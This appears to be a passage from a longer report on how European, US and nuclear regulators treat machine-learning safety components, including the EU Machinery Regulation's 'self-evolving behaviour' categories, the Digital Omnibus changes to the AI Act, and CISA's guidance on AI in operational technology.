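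The amendment clarifies that the restrictions apply to software that runs on the railway, so a programmer may use a language model to draft test cases or documents. CENELEC attaches conditions to such tools, such as requiring developers to record which version of a changing cloud service they used.

In the United States, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) gives guidance on AI in machine safety. It is partly about communication between data scientists and the people who know a machine's hazards, because each group often knows little about the other's subject.

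### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law specifies who must check a product before anyone may sell it. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. (The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) The regulation sets health and safety requirements for most machinery without always requiring an outside check, but an independent body must assess products in six higher-risk categories.

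Four of the six are familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts and the guards on drive shafts. The other two involve machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions;
- machines with such a system built in, if nobody has put the system on the market separately. The independent body then assesses only that system.

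The regulation therefore permits learned safety components and puts them under outside scrutiny. A learned controller that only runs the machine is not in either category, because it does not ensure a safety function. The regulation also doesn't specify a miss rate, so for now the assessor has to rely on TR 5469, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and their own judgement to decide how good a camera model must be.

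### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". If the phrase covers only models that keep learning after delivery, the two categories will affect very few products, because nearly all models in industrial use are frozen. If it covers any model that learned its behaviour from data, the categories will affect almost every learned safety component.

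Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. In its view, the regulation applies to systems that are able to adapt, regardless of when the learning happens. A frozen network responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed, and this unpredictability is what worries regulators. On this reading, a frozen anomaly detector in a safety function needs third-party assessment just as a continuously learning one does. Intertek, a testing and certification company, sells services for complying with the regulation, so it would gain business if its reading prevailed.

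The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading. A frozen model's behaviour does not evolve once the model is in the machine, and it did not evolve by itself before that, because engineers trained the model, selected a version and stopped. If lawmakers had wanted to cover every trained model, they could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving".

On the other hand, the narrow reading would leave the categories nearly empty. IEC 61511 excludes dynamic reconfiguration from the controllers it covers, and TR 5469 allows only offline learning in safety functions, so few engineers would build a product that fits the narrow reading. It would be odd for the law to require an independent check only for a design that professional guidance already discourages. The words "fully or partially" also suggest that the lawmakers meant to cover a wider group.

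Neither argument is decisive. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the cautious choice for a frozen camera model is to have it assessed. An unnecessary assessment wastes money and time, but a manufacturer that skips a required one has sold a safety component unlawfully and may have to withdraw it.

### The Digital Omnibus and machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added a second set of duties. It treats some AI systems as "high-risk", including safety components in products that need third-party assessment, and sets requirements in areas such as data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial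 intelligence*. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

The Omnibus made three changes that affect shutdown paths. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. It limited the term "safety component" to AI likely to harm people or property, so an assistant that only optimises performance will not count if its failure endangers nobody. It also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, so the rules for high-risk AI in machines now come only from the Machinery Regulation.

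The Machinery Regulation does not yet contain detailed duties like those in the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to add them through a delegated act, a measure that fills in part of a law without reopening the whole text. The delegated act must provide an equivalent level of health and safety.

Industry argued that, without the change, two laws would regulate the same component. A safety camera's manufacturer might have had to show under each law that the camera was reliable, with different paperwork and possibly different assessors. Parts of the machinery industry also argued that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

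The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the change, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the change replaced definite duties with a promise. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Without a record of what the system detected, nobody can find out whether the sensor, the training data or the model was at fault. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but ETUC points out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law lacks. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as this brake.

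Under the new timetable, the AI Act's duties for built-in safety components would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, so the gap is shorter than the two-year limbo the unions describe. ETUC's concern about the content of the rules is stronger. Functional safety rules mainly address how often a function fails, and an average miss rate would hide that a camera misses people in wheelchairs much more often than others. A duty to examine training data for bias could reveal this, but it is not certain that the delegated act will include one.

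The AI Act counts a built-in safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If the delegated act keeps that condition and "self-evolving" is read narrowly to exclude frozen models, those models could be exempt from both the third-party assessment and the new duties.

The exemption covers only machinery. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which Myklebust and colleagues quote, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus delays the duties for these uses until December 2027 but keeps them in the AI Act. A trained model that helps protect a public gas network could therefore fall under the AI Act, while the same model in a packaging machine would fall under the Machinery Regulation.

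### Security agencies on language models

The guidance that CISA and agencies from six other countries published on 3 December 2025 is not legally binding. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies say owners may also apply it to older statistical methods and to automation based on fixed logic.

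On safety decisions, the guidance mainly urges caution about language models. Marcus Fowler, who heads the security company Darktrace Federal, says in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* that it "encourages caution around LLM-first approaches for making safety decisions", because such models are unpredictable and hard to explain. His summary may be milder or stronger than the agencies' own wording. The agencies also report, without objecting, that some industrial controllers already run small trained models to maintain a known safe state. They therefore seem to distinguish between a small frozen model with one task and a language model that interprets a situation and decides what to do. The developers of the accelerator agents described earlier made the same distinction when they kept their language models out of the shutdown path.

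Under the guidance, companies should also train staff to interpret AI output and not to rely on it too heavily. This matters most where a model only advises. An operator who always follows the advice has in effect handed the decision to the model, but the plant's risk analysis still credits a person with making it.

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have so far published more about how they might regulate AI than about what they would accept. In one report, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers how existing regulation could safely allow AI and proposes a route towards adopting it. Its examples are predictive maintenance, autonomous vehicles that clean up old sites, and systems that support operators when something goes wrong, none of which would shut down a reactor. The joint paper by the British, American and Canadian regulators, discussed earlier on retraining,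 is likewise a set of principles.

International standards for nuclear plants are at a similar stage. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023) is a technical report on AI in instrumentation and control. It gives an example set of autonomy levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and proposes a structure for AI standards that IEC had not yet written.

A company using a trained model in a reactor's protection system would therefore have to justify it under the rules for other safety software. In Britain, those rules include the limit described earlier, under which the lowest PFD that can be claimed is 0.0001.
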